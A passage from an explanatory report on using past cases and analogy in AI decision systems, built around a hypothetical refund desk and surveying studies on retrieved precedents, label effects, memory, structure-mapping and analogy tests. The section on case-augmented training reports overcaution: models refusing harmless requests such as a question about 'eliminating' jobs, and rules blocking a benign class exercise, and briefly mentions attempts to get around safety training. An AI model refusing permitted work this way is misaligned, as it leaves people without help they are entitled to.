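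Chen and Zhang also simulated smaller search windows by dropping the more distant cases. Accuracy levelled off at about three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in Games. It was erratic with one or three cases, although no difference between neighbouring window sizes was statistically significant. Every case in a small window may also have the wrong decision. For example, if the search returns only C for N, no choice of precedents can lead to a refund.

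To find out whether precedents need to be binding, Chen and Zhang asked the human participants for a second verdict, which could depart from the precedents they had picked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts from guidelines. In AmItheAsshole they were 20 points better. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with the language model, because the precedents would not all fit into its input. Models now accept much longer inputs, and the later experiments in this section mostly let the model read the past cases and then decide freely.

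### Cases and written rules in newer models

With newer models and a more detailed policy, the advantage of cases over rules can disappear. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models judge posts from the social network Bluesky. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the violations and most of the posts it flags are violations. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full written policy. It scored 0.59 with past decisions instead, ten typical ones for each kind of violation plus ten safe posts. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. Using cases instead of the policy cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

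This result differs from Chen and Zhang's partly because of the quality of the written rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed enforcement rules, with exceptions for each kind of violation, raised F1 by up to 25 percent over shorter versions of the policy. A builder with only a page of general guidelines has more to gain from past cases than one with detailed rules.

The choice of cases also made a large difference. When the team replaced the typical violations with the past violations most similar to each post, performance dropped sharply because the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This was probably because every harmless post now appeared with the violations it most resembled, while the safe examples came from a separate collection. A refund desk could similarly deny too many claims if it compared each one with the most similar past denials but not the most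 similar past refunds.

Cases can also supplement rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. The models had to choose which rule a post broke, if any. Adding the five nearest past decisions to the full rules raised Jev's accuracy by 12, 5 and 22 points on three tests. Laya's accuracy changed by −1, +1 and +9 points.

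The 5-point gain came from a test on many Reddit communities, with precedents taken only from a separate training set. It raised Jev's accuracy to 54 percent, while a system that never found a violation would have scored 50 percent. Limiting Jev's options to the rules that the retrieved posts had broken raised its accuracy to 58 percent, but only because it cleared more posts. With this limit, it named the right rule for 29 percent of the violations, down from 44 percent. The limit is risky for unfamiliar cases because no similar post may have broken the right rule.

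### Training on cases instead of long rule lists

Developers can also use past cases to train a model. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. They suspected that long rule lists make models rigid. For example, an instructor may want students to practise an attack on a simple website the class hosts itself. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would stop the model from helping, although the exercise is fairly harmless in this setting.

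They first compared two versions of the instructions, without any training. One had a long list of rules, and the other had a short general principle with a few example cases. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | No instructions | Long rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
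| Deepthought-8B | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The long rules made one model worse. They also made all three less helpful with harmless requests, possibly because the models reacted to alarming words. One such request was a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

The team then developed CADA, short for case-augmented deliberative alignment, and used it to train the two 8B models on 500 harmful requests. Each model reasons from the short principle and the cases, then answers. It gets a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasons and 1 for refusing with reasons. A penalty keeps it from changing too much from the original model.

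After training, both models answered 0.2 percent of the harmful requests in the same test. They also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. LLaMA-3-8B answered 89.1 percent of these, up from 88.0, and Deepthought-8B answered 91.2 percent, up from 88.8. Both models also became better at resisting deliberate attempts to get around their training, although Deepthought-8B still failed often.

The cases alone do not explain the drop in needless refusals. When the team trained the two models only to imitate case-based reasoning, without the rewards, the models answered just 85.2 and 86.6 percent of harmless requests. The version with cases also had much shorter rules, so comparing it with the long-rule version does not isolate the effect of the cases, and the team never trained a model on long rules with the same rewards. The results still suggest that cases and a short principle can replace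 a long rule list in small models. However, a refund desk could not correct one bad precedent in such a model without retraining it.

### Recorded decisions and facts

Each past case given to a language model has two parts: its facts and its recorded decision, or label. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how each part affects the model's verdict in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine paraphrased policies from organisations such as Airbnb and Apple. They kept 65 close calls, which the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four tries.

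For each close call, the researchers wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval under the rules and three whose facts called for denial. They then gave the model the written rules and three of these near-copies, and asked it to decide the original request. The near-copies carried approval labels, denial labels or no labels.

One refund request was about a rented apartment where the hot water ran out after ten minutes of showering. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it in three of six tries. When given three weaker claims, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, DeepSeek always approved the request if those claims were labeled as approved or had no labels, and never did if they were labeled as denied. It also never approved the request when given three stronger claims without labels, such as one about having no hot water at all.

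The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests, in percent. Without past cases, it approved 51.5 percent.

| Labels on the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| None | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Changing the labels from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 points, averaged over the two columns. Without labels, the facts had the opposite effect, and past cases that deserved approval led to an approval rate about 24 points lower than cases that deserved denial.

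When the past cases are correctly labelled, the two effects nearly cancel. DeepSeek approved 40 percent of requests shown alongside correctly approved cases and 32 percent of those shown alongside correctly denied ones. A builder who tested only correctly labelled cases might therefore conclude that past cases hardly matter.

The most extreme results, 76.7 and 6.4 percent, both come from wrong labels. There is some reason to follow those labels, because if a desk really had approved a weaker claim, the a fortiori rule would require it to approve a stronger one. But here the written rules had authority and the records were wrong.

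Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that changed only facts relevant to the rule that made the request a close call, because the original near-copies often depended on a different rule. The table lists the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Labels, original set | Labels, same rule | Facts, original set | Facts, same rule |
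|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | none detected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none detected | none detected | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none detected | none detected | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | none detected | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

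On average, Opus and Sol, the largest models of the two families, showed no detectable pull towards the labels, and Sol moved slightly away from them in the second set. But in that set, approval labels still made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20. The facts affected all six models.

Instructions to give past decisions less weight only partly reduced the label effect. In a separate run, DeepSeek's label effect was 39.0 points without an added instruction. It fell to 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions. Letting the model reason before answering also reduced the effect, from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a test with invented policies.

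### Why strong past cases can hurt a claim

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model works out from approvable cases what the new request lacks, even if the rules do not require it. After reading about a guest with no hot water all winter, it may treat a total failure as the standard. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for approval and make the new request look weak.

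They compared requests that people would approve with those people would deny. The effect was almost the same in both groups (−24.6 and −25.0 points), so the comparison does not favour either explanation. Under both, an approved precedent can count against the claim it was meant to support. If the refund desk shows a model the precedent A, where the host had a worn lock, the model may find the guest in N less deserving because N's host did nothing wrong.

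### Less similar cases and wrong records

Labels had much less influence when the past cases were less similar to the request. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect was 6.3 points, too small to count as detected, compared with 39.6 points for near-copies of the request itself. The facts of the past cases still had an effect of −16.7 points. An unfamiliar case has no near-copies on file, so the precedents retrieved for it may influence the model mostly through their facts, in a direction the builder did not intend.

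The team also built a case base from all 780 near-copies and used a keyword search to choose three for each request. When they flipped every stored label, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. It still moved 15.6 points when they removed each request's own near-copies from the case base. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

But retrieval also made these two models less accurate. Three annotators had judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, and agreed on whether to approve or deny 39 of them. Sol matched their answer in 94.9 percent of decisions when it saw no past cases. When the search added correctly labelled cases, agreement with the annotators fell by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus. Flipping the labels on those cases raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. So a model that ignores wrong labels can still be less accurate with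 past cases than without them.

The design limits how far these results extend. The team wrote the requests and near-copies with an AI assistant, and a real case base would rarely hold six near-copies of a new claim. They selected requests that were close calls for DeepSeek but may not be for other models. The study used only nine policies, and the tests across models used three repetitions. For 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, the policy did not directly settle the answer, so "agreement with people" means agreement with a consensus on a hard question. Decisions on claims with an obvious answer would probably shift much less.

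### Judges that keep their own standard

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that giving models examples made little difference. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether requests to a chatbot were safe under a written policy. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the average F1 was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with two to four correctly labelled examples and 0.69 with wrongly labelled ones. On a public test of chatbot answers, wrong labels lowered the average F1 from 0.69 to 0.57, but a few of the weaker models caused most of that drop.

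These results are compatible with the large label effect in DeepSeek. Alloula and colleagues chose their examples at random, and Yao and colleagues found that labels lose most of their influence when the past cases are less similar to the new one. Models also learn a lot about safety in training, so their judgments about it are probably harder to change than their judgments about whether ten minutes of hot water is enough.

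New facts helped more than examples. The team wrote 194 requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2025, which most of the models could not have learned about in training. Adding a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, and by 0.19 for one model. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, probably because the models already knew most of the terms. In both sets, the models changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. For a case like N, a few sentences on how a remote update can disable a lock may therefore help more than another precedent.

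The models adjusted poorly when the policy contradicted what they had learned. The team rewrote the definition of "unsafe", for example by reversing how it treated two of the five categories. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of verdicts, but the models changed only about 5 percent.

The models' difficulty seems to arise when a new rule conflicts with a standard they already have, not simply from a failure to understand the new definitions. When the team kept the content the same but asked for "A" or "B" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the models adjusted more than twice as much. Most of them also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe.

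A refund desk could have the same problem. Suppose the platform decides that hosts must pay for software faults. A model that has learned that people should not pay for what they cannot control may keep denying these claims, even when it is given the new rule. Neutral names for the verdicts might help, but the desk would have to test this on its own claims. Alloula and colleagues also warn that judges that adapt more easily are easier to mislead with wrong or irrelevant information.

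### Checks before using past cases

A builder can repeat the audit by Yao and colleagues with their own rules, model and case base, and add a test for changed rules:

1. Collect close calls, which the model approves on some tries and denies on others. Ask several people to decide them from the written rules alone.
2. Run the model with and without retrieved cases, and compare both sets of verdicts with the people's answers. If the cases lower agreement, do not show them to the model.
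3. Write near-copies of each close call, some that clearly deserve approval and some that clearly deserve denial. Show them with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.
4. Flip the labels in a copy of the case base and measure how far the verdicts move.
5. Change a rule so that certain verdicts ought to change, and count how many do.
6. Repeat the checks whenever the model changes, because even models from the same family differ widely.

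In one near-copy of N, the host might ignore the lock maker's warning about the update, and in another, the lock might work again after five minutes. Since each near-copy changes only a fact or two, the desk can see which facts affect the model's decision.

### Maintaining the case base

Experiments confirm that it is dangerous to let a system store its own unchecked verdicts. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three AI agents that reuse their past work. One answered questions from health records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. The team compared four ways of adding past work to an agent's memory, and the table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

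| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents tended to copy the output of similar records, so stored mistakes led to more mistakes. In the driving task, storing records approved by a language model gave worse results than storing nothing. A refund desk has no answer key for a new kind of claim, so a person should check a verdict before it becomes a precedent.

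Correct decisions can also make poor precedents. Feng and colleagues would be wary of cases that lack key details or on which people have no firm view. The desk should therefore fill any gaps in N's file before storing the decision.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the social platform Xiaohongshu in which the 16 nearest past cases vote on each post. A case can vote only if its similarity to the post meets that case's own threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. The paper recommends keeping the number of cases per label balanced, since a common label can otherwise win votes just by being common. It also advises against storing many near-identical cases, because they can repeat the same labelling error and outvote the other cases.

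Their system also handled a policy change well, one that altered the right label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts. The team updated the labels in the case base without retraining any model, and average recall, the share of posts of each kind that the system identified correctly, fell from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. A fine-tuned model's average recall fell from 76.6 to 65.6 percent. This is evidence that relabelling works, but people had to supply the new labels, so it doesn't show that the system can work out the consequences of a new policy by itself.

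A case base may also need pruning. *Remembering to Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) proposed considering which problems a system could still solve after a deletion, as well as how well it would perform. According to *Remembering to Add*, this method classifies cases by how many problems they cover and how far the system can adapt them. *Remembering to Add* instead recommends choosing carefully which cases to add.

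The refund desk can apply this idea to its own cases. Suppose its file includes D, in which it refunded a guest whose entrance was blocked by a burst water main. Under the a fortiori rule, D settles every claim that A settles, so the desk could delete A without reopening any claims. Deleting D would reopen N and several other kinds of claim. But deleting A would make D the desk's only refund precedent, so the staff should first check that D was decided correctly.

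Automatic clean-up can damage a store of precedents. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that merges cases whose similarity exceeds 0.92 and halves its confidence in stored facts every 30 days. Merging would be dangerous for precedents, because two nearly identical claims with opposite verdicts show which small differences change the desk's decision. Gradual decay would also be wrong, because a sound decision on a rare claim does not weaken with age. It can, however, become obsolete on the day a rule changes. The desk should therefore store the date of each decision and the rule it applied, so that staff can find and review the affected cases when that rule changes.

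## Transferring a decision by analogy

Applying an old decision to case N, where a software update locked the guest out, requires working out which parts of the two cases correspond. The lock's maker might correspond to the host in A, who supplied a bad lock, or to the power company in C, which stopped supplying a service. Distance measures and factor lists skip this step because they record which features are present but not how the people and things in a case relate to one another. An analogy uses those relations to transfer a decision from one case to another.

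### Structure-mapping theory

A widely used theory of how people do this comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, describes a situation with four kinds of element:

- objects, such as the sun and a planet
- attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow")
- relations, which connect two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun")
- higher-order relations, which connect other relations ("the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it")

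When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. They conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also drop some relations. For example, the sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. The difference in mass is connected to distance, attraction and motion (if the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it), while the difference in temperature is not part of that system.

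The amount of overlap matters much less. Gentner points out that "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

Two more rules keep a match consistent. Each element may correspond to at most one element of the other case, and if two relations match, the things they connect must match in the same roles. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both rules with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido corresponds to the second Fluffy, because both do the chasing, and the first Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky. The two Fluffys can't correspond to each other, even though they are identical. Similarly, if a guest at the refund desk has changed the lock and the host can't get in, the host corresponds to the guest in A.

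### Running the engine on case N

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program based on this theory. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner first described it in full in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. SME needs each case to be written as a set of relations. Suppose the desk writes its cases as follows, where FAILED(old lock, guest) means that the old lock stopped working for the guest.

| Case | Relations | Decision and recorded reason |
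|---|---|---|
| A | SUPPLIED(host, old lock); FAILED(old lock, guest) | Refund, because the host supplied the lock that failed |
| C | DISABLED(power company, electricity); FAILED(electricity, guest); CAUSED(DISABLED, FAILED) | Denial, because an outside company caused the failure |
| N | SUPPLIED(host, smart lock); SUPPLIED(maker, update); DISABLED(maker, smart lock); FAILED(smart lock, guest); CAUSED(DISABLED, FAILED) | Open |

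SME compares N with one past case at a time:

1. It finds local matches by pairing every relation with every identical relation in the other case, along with the objects they connect. It ignores conflicts at this point. The SUPPLIED relation in A matches both of those in N, so the old lock is a possible match for the smart lock and for the update.
2. It combines the local matches into consistent groups and scores each group by its size and the depth of its structure. For C and N, CAUSED joins DISABLED and FAILED into one group, in which the power company corresponds to the lock's maker and the electricity to the smart lock. For A and N, each group contains only one relation.
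3. It builds a whole mapping by starting with the best group and adding others that do not conflict. For A, FAILED pairs the old lock with the smart lock. SME can add the match in which the host supplied the smart lock, but not the one in which the maker supplied the update.
4. It draws candidate inferences by copying across what the old case has and the new one lacks. From A, it infers a refund because the host supplied the smart lock that failed. From C, it infers a denial because the maker caused the failure.

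Both mappings are sound, since they obey the consistency rules and use relations that N has. A simplified version of the score gives each matched relation one point, plus one for any matched relation directly above it. C scores 5, with one point for CAUSED and two each for DISABLED and FAILED. A scores only 2, so the desk would deny the refund.

Now suppose the staff add to the descriptions of A and N that the guest needed this lock to get in because the host had fitted it, which is true in both cases. This adds a NEEDED relation and a CAUSED relation that links NEEDED to SUPPLIED. A's score rises to 6, and the best match now supports a refund, even though the events in N are the same as before.

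The score has this weakness because Gentner's rules depend on the form of a description, not its content. They favour connected relations, whatever those relations are about, so the score cannot show whether it matters more under the refund rules who supplied the lock or who disabled it. Gentner and Forbus leave it to checks outside the engine to establish whether an inference is valid in the new case and relevant to the reasoner's goal.

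### Choosing between two sound mappings

The choice between A and C could depend on the purpose of the refund rules. If they exist so that nobody pays for a room they can't use, the match with A matters more, because the guest in C was already inside. If they exist to make hosts look after their property, C is the better guide, since this host had nothing to repair.

The desk could also decide N by a principle. For instance, it might hold that anyone who chooses equipment for a business bears the risk that the supplier will break it. A host chooses a smart lock but has little choice about the power grid, so the desk would grant a refund in N. It would then have to accept the principle in other cases too, such as when a host's booking software crashes.

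Further cases can test whether a recorded reason is enough to justify a decision. Suppose the host hired an electrician who wired the lock badly, and the guest couldn't get in. An outsider caused that failure as well. If the staff would still pay, then "an outsider caused it" can't be enough for a denial. Case D, the refund for the entrance blocked by a burst water main, is a real decision that shows the same thing.

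Caputo notes that analogy depends on principles to determine what is relevant, but principles have gaps too. *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (Blass, 2023) describes the legal scholar Lloyd Weinreb's argument that no true rule covers every detail of a case, so lawyers need analogies to get from the rule to the facts. Even if the desk adopts the principle about business equipment, it must still decide whether the maker's update is part of the equipment the host chose.

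### Finding a case to map

Running SME on every stored case would take too much computation. *MAC/FAC* ("many are called but few are chosen"; Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) adds a faster first stage. The program counts how often each relation and each type of object appears in a case, ignoring how they connect. It ranks the stored cases by the dot product of their counts with the new case's counts, and passes up to three of the best to SME.

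With the first set of descriptions, N's dot product is 6 with A and 5 with C. Dividing each by the length of the stored case's list of counts, so that long descriptions gain no advantage, gives 2.7 and 2.0. The first stage therefore ranks A above C, while SME initially ranked C higher. This makes no difference with three cases on file. But if the desk had a thousand claims about locks, three of them would probably fill all three places, and SME would never receive C.

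Forbus and colleagues designed the program to imitate human memory. People comparing two situations judge their similarity mostly by structure, but surface details have more influence on what they recall. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that researchers later disputed the claim about recall. In any case, an AI judge has no reason to copy a weakness of human memory. Blass explains that experts are better at finding useful analogies partly because they have labels for the patterns in their field. The desk could likewise tag C with "an outside company disabled something the guest was using" and search for that tag, though this only helps with patterns that somebody has already noticed.

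### Learning schemas from court cases

Blass and Kenneth Forbus applied these tools to real judgments. Their programs learn schemas, which are general descriptions of what several cases have in common. The usual method merges a new case with the most similar stored one if SME's score exceeds a threshold. The schema records how many of the merged cases contained each fact, so details peculiar to one case can drop out.

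Blass and Forbus explain in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* that this worked badly on trespass cases from Illinois. In one case, a motorcyclist rode into a bank's car park at night, hit a chain and died. In another, a neighbour destroyed a fence that stood partly on the plaintiff's land, and the plaintiff's father later died. The trespasser was the plaintiff in the first case and the defendant in the second. SME matched the wrong elements because both cases included a death and both plaintiffs owned something. The descriptions also lacked the causal relations that would have linked the relevant facts.

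Blass and Forbus therefore replaced the similarity threshold with a check on the verdict. Their program hides the verdict of the new case, maps a stored case onto it, and merges the two only if the mapping would have produced the right verdict. It can then apply what it has learned in three ways:

- Direct analogy takes the verdict from the best match among all schemas and single cases.
- Reasoning from liability schemas uses only schemas built from cases in which someone was liable. If the mapping predicts facts that the new case lacks, the program treats them as missing elements of the claim and finds no liability.
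- Rule application turns each liability schema into an if-then rule, using facts present in more than 60 percent of its cases. If no rule applies, nobody is liable.

In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), Blass and Forbus tested these methods on 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. Each program had to identify who had done what to whom. The table shows how many of each program's first answers were right.

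| Method | All 100 cases | 71 with liability | 29 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct analogy | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Liability schemas | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Rules from schemas | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| legalBERT (a language model) | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-J (a language model) | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Rules did best, but a program with no rules would have scored 29 under the same marking by never finding anyone liable. The liability schemas matched only two of the 71 cases with liability. They probably still contained irrelevant facts, and the program counted the absence of any such fact against the claim. The comparison with language models is also dated, because both models were small even in 2023. LegalBERT also had the easier task of choosing among four answers.

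The programs did better when they could check an answer against the true verdict and try again. With up to six attempts, direct analogy solved 46 cases instead of 17. A judge deciding a real case has no true verdict to check against, but the result shows that a useful precedent was often among the program's first few choices but not ranked first.

Eleven of the 17 correct first answers came by direct analogy from single cases that had never merged into a schema. A refund desk should therefore keep its odd cases even after drawing general rules from the rest, since one of them may be the only useful match for an unfamiliar claim.

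### Analogies between the facts themselves

According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, novel cases often depend on a narrower comparison than one between whole cases. Someone has to decide which factors are present before comparing two cases by their factors, and that can require an analogy between particular people or things.

One of their examples starts from *Dillon v. Legg*, in which a California court allowed a mother to sue a driver for emotional distress after she saw her child die in a road accident. The closeness of her relationship to the victim mattered. If the witness had been the child's kindergarten teacher, a lawyer might argue that teachers are like mothers because they love the children they look after. The other side would reply that a teacher has many children in her care and looks after them less intimately. Those objections would be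 weaker against a nurse who had brought the child up. The precedent can be compared with each new case, but it does not settle which other relationships are close enough.

In *California v. Carney*, police searched a motor home in a public car park without a warrant. US law allows such searches of cars but generally not of homes. The motor home resembled a car because it could drive away, a home because it had a bed and a refrigerator, and luggage because it held personal belongings. Most of the judges treated it as a vehicle because its owner was using it as one at the time, and they took its location as evidence of that use.

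N raises the same difficulty. A smart lock that its maker can disable is partly the host's equipment, like the lock in A, and partly an outside service, like the electricity in C. Whether the cause was "outside the host's control" depends on which comparison the desk accepts.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubted that computers would ever be able to transfer decisions by analogy in new situations, partly because of the work involved. Comparing a motor home with a house takes common-sense knowledge, which they assumed people would have to enter into an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and how they relate. The largest attempt, Cyc, began in 1984 and had almost a million general statements after 13 years of work. A US defence project that used Cyc still needed another 80,000 statements to answer its first year's test questions.

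Their other reason was that people disagree about the ontology itself. The two sides in *Carney* classified the motor home differently, and the court had to choose between them. Listing motor homes as vehicles in the ontology would have decided the case in advance.

Language models have greatly weakened the first objection, because they acquire everyday knowledge from text, so nobody has to enter it by hand. The second objection still stands. A model can list the ways a smart lock resembles a power supply, but anyone who agrees to classify the lock as a power supply has already decided most of the case.

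### Letting language models write the descriptions

The work of describing each case has also limited mapping engines. GREBE, a 1991 program for workers' compensation claims, relied on people to translate 20 precedents into logic. Blass and Forbus automated the translation, but someone first had to rewrite each judgment in English about as simple as an elementary school textbook's. The eight short sentences about the motorcyclist became about 40 logical statements, and none of them explained how the facts led to the verdict.

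A language model could write these descriptions and leave the matching to an engine, which would guarantee one-to-one matches. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues from tests of GPT-4 and related models that language models do not reliably produce such matches by themselves.

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this type called YARN. A language model splits a story into events and describes each one more abstractly. For example, it labels "Johnny had too many projects" as a workload, a struggle, and the main event of the story. YARN then compares the events of two stories by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and builds a one-to-one mapping between them. Unlike SME, it does not match explicit relations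 between relations, so that information has to come from the abstract labels.

The team tested YARN with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Given a story, the system had to pick the analogous one from four candidates in the first test and from two in the second. In the second test, an analogy is "near" if the right answer shares surface details with the original story, and "far" if it does not. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the best of the main settings in each column.

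| Test and model | Guessing | Model alone | Mapping of plain events | Mapping with abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates, Qwen | 25 | 41 | 17 | 46 |
| Four candidates, Llama | 25 | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Near analogies, Qwen | 50 | 79 | 67 | 69 |
| Near analogies, Llama | 50 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Far analogies, Qwen | 50 | 52 | 24 | 47 |
| Far analogies, Llama | 50 | 42 | 20 | 46 |

Abstractions made the mapping much better, especially for far analogies, but its accuracy on those was still worse than guessing. The comparison with the models alone also favors YARN, because those models received lists of events instead of whole stories. When Qwen read the whole stories and looked for their general message, it got 88 percent of the near analogies right. With four candidates, it scored 44 percent, almost as much as YARN.

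The hardest questions paired a right answer that looked different from the original story with a wrong answer that looked similar. On these questions, mapping individual events with Qwen scored only 41 percent. YARN beat guessing on every type of question only when it reduced each story to a single phrase, which left no separate parts to map.

Khojasteh and colleagues found errors at every stage. The language model sometimes changed the facts, for instance turning a neighbour who had just graduated into a worker. It described "Lily told a joke" as a kind of speech and missed that she was using humour to cope with a difficulty. It also often misjudged whether one event resulted from an earlier one. In the mapping stage, phrases such as "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" could get a high similarity score because they share words.

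Mistakes about causes would do the most damage in N. If the model recorded that the smart lock failed but left out the maker's part in the failure, the match with C would lose two of its three relations, and the argument for denial would disappear. Staff can catch this by reading the five relations before they run the engine, which they couldn't do with an embedding. They could also have the model describe the claim several times. If the best match changes between descriptions, as it did when the staff added why the guest needed the lock, a person should choose the precedent.

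## How well language models draw analogies

A language model could also draw an analogy without a mapping engine. To decide case N, where a software update locked the guest out, it would have to find a useful precedent unprompted, map that precedent onto the new facts, and judge whether the remaining differences matter. Researchers have tested mapping much more than the other two abilities, and a single score often combines these abilities. A model that maps well can still choose the wrong precedent or treat a trivial difference as decisive.

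### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

Letter-string problems test whether a solver can apply a rule to new material. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. The new material can also be words. If a b c becomes a b d, then "cold, cool, warm" becomes "cold, cool, hot".

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student. It also did better on number grids, a puzzle the researchers invented for the study so that GPT-3 could not have seen it before. They concluded that the model could reason by analogy without training for the task.

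Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on the ordinary alphabet, which appears in its training data countless times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested it with a scrambled one:

- Letters 1 to 13: x y l k w b f z t n j r q
- Letters 14 to 26: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

In an alphabet where n comes after t and s comes after c, if b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s. The rule is the same as in the first example. GPT-3 mostly failed on problems with this alphabet, while people still did well.

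In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People's accuracy barely changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell. On harder problems, such as those with every letter doubled, people also did poorly, scoring 36 percent to GPT-4's 27. On the number grids, GPT-4 fell from 81 to 48 percent when the empty cell was no longer always in the bottom right corner, while people went from 72 to 77.

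### Whether the models failed at analogy or at counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, which language models were bad at. They let GPT-4 write and run code. An earlier version of the paper (2024) shows GPT-4's work on a problem where q a h v becomes q a h m. Its code looked up each letter's position in the scrambled alphabet and found that the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then moved the last letter of k w b f two places and got the right answer, k w b t.

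GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code. Without code it got 22 percent right, and the version that had code did no better when told not to use it. On its own, GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters only 11 percent of the time. The team also made up a second alphabet that GPT-4 could not have seen, and the results with code were nearly the same.

Lewis and Mitchell had seen an early version of this argument and disagreed. They argued that a solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter, only that s comes next. Their checks support this, since GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even in scrambled alphabets. Difficulty with counting is therefore a good explanation for errors on problems that skip a letter, but a weaker one for errors on problems that use the next letter.

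Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from applying a different rule that also fitted the example. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule may be to sort the letters into alphabetical order or to swap the second and fourth. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. 38 percent of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule like this, and an earlier study had found 39 percent for people. The refund desk has the same difficulty because its lockout rule and host-control rule both fit its three past cases. In a letter-string test the researchers decide beforehand which rule is right, but nobody has decided this for N.

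### The best models now solve these problems

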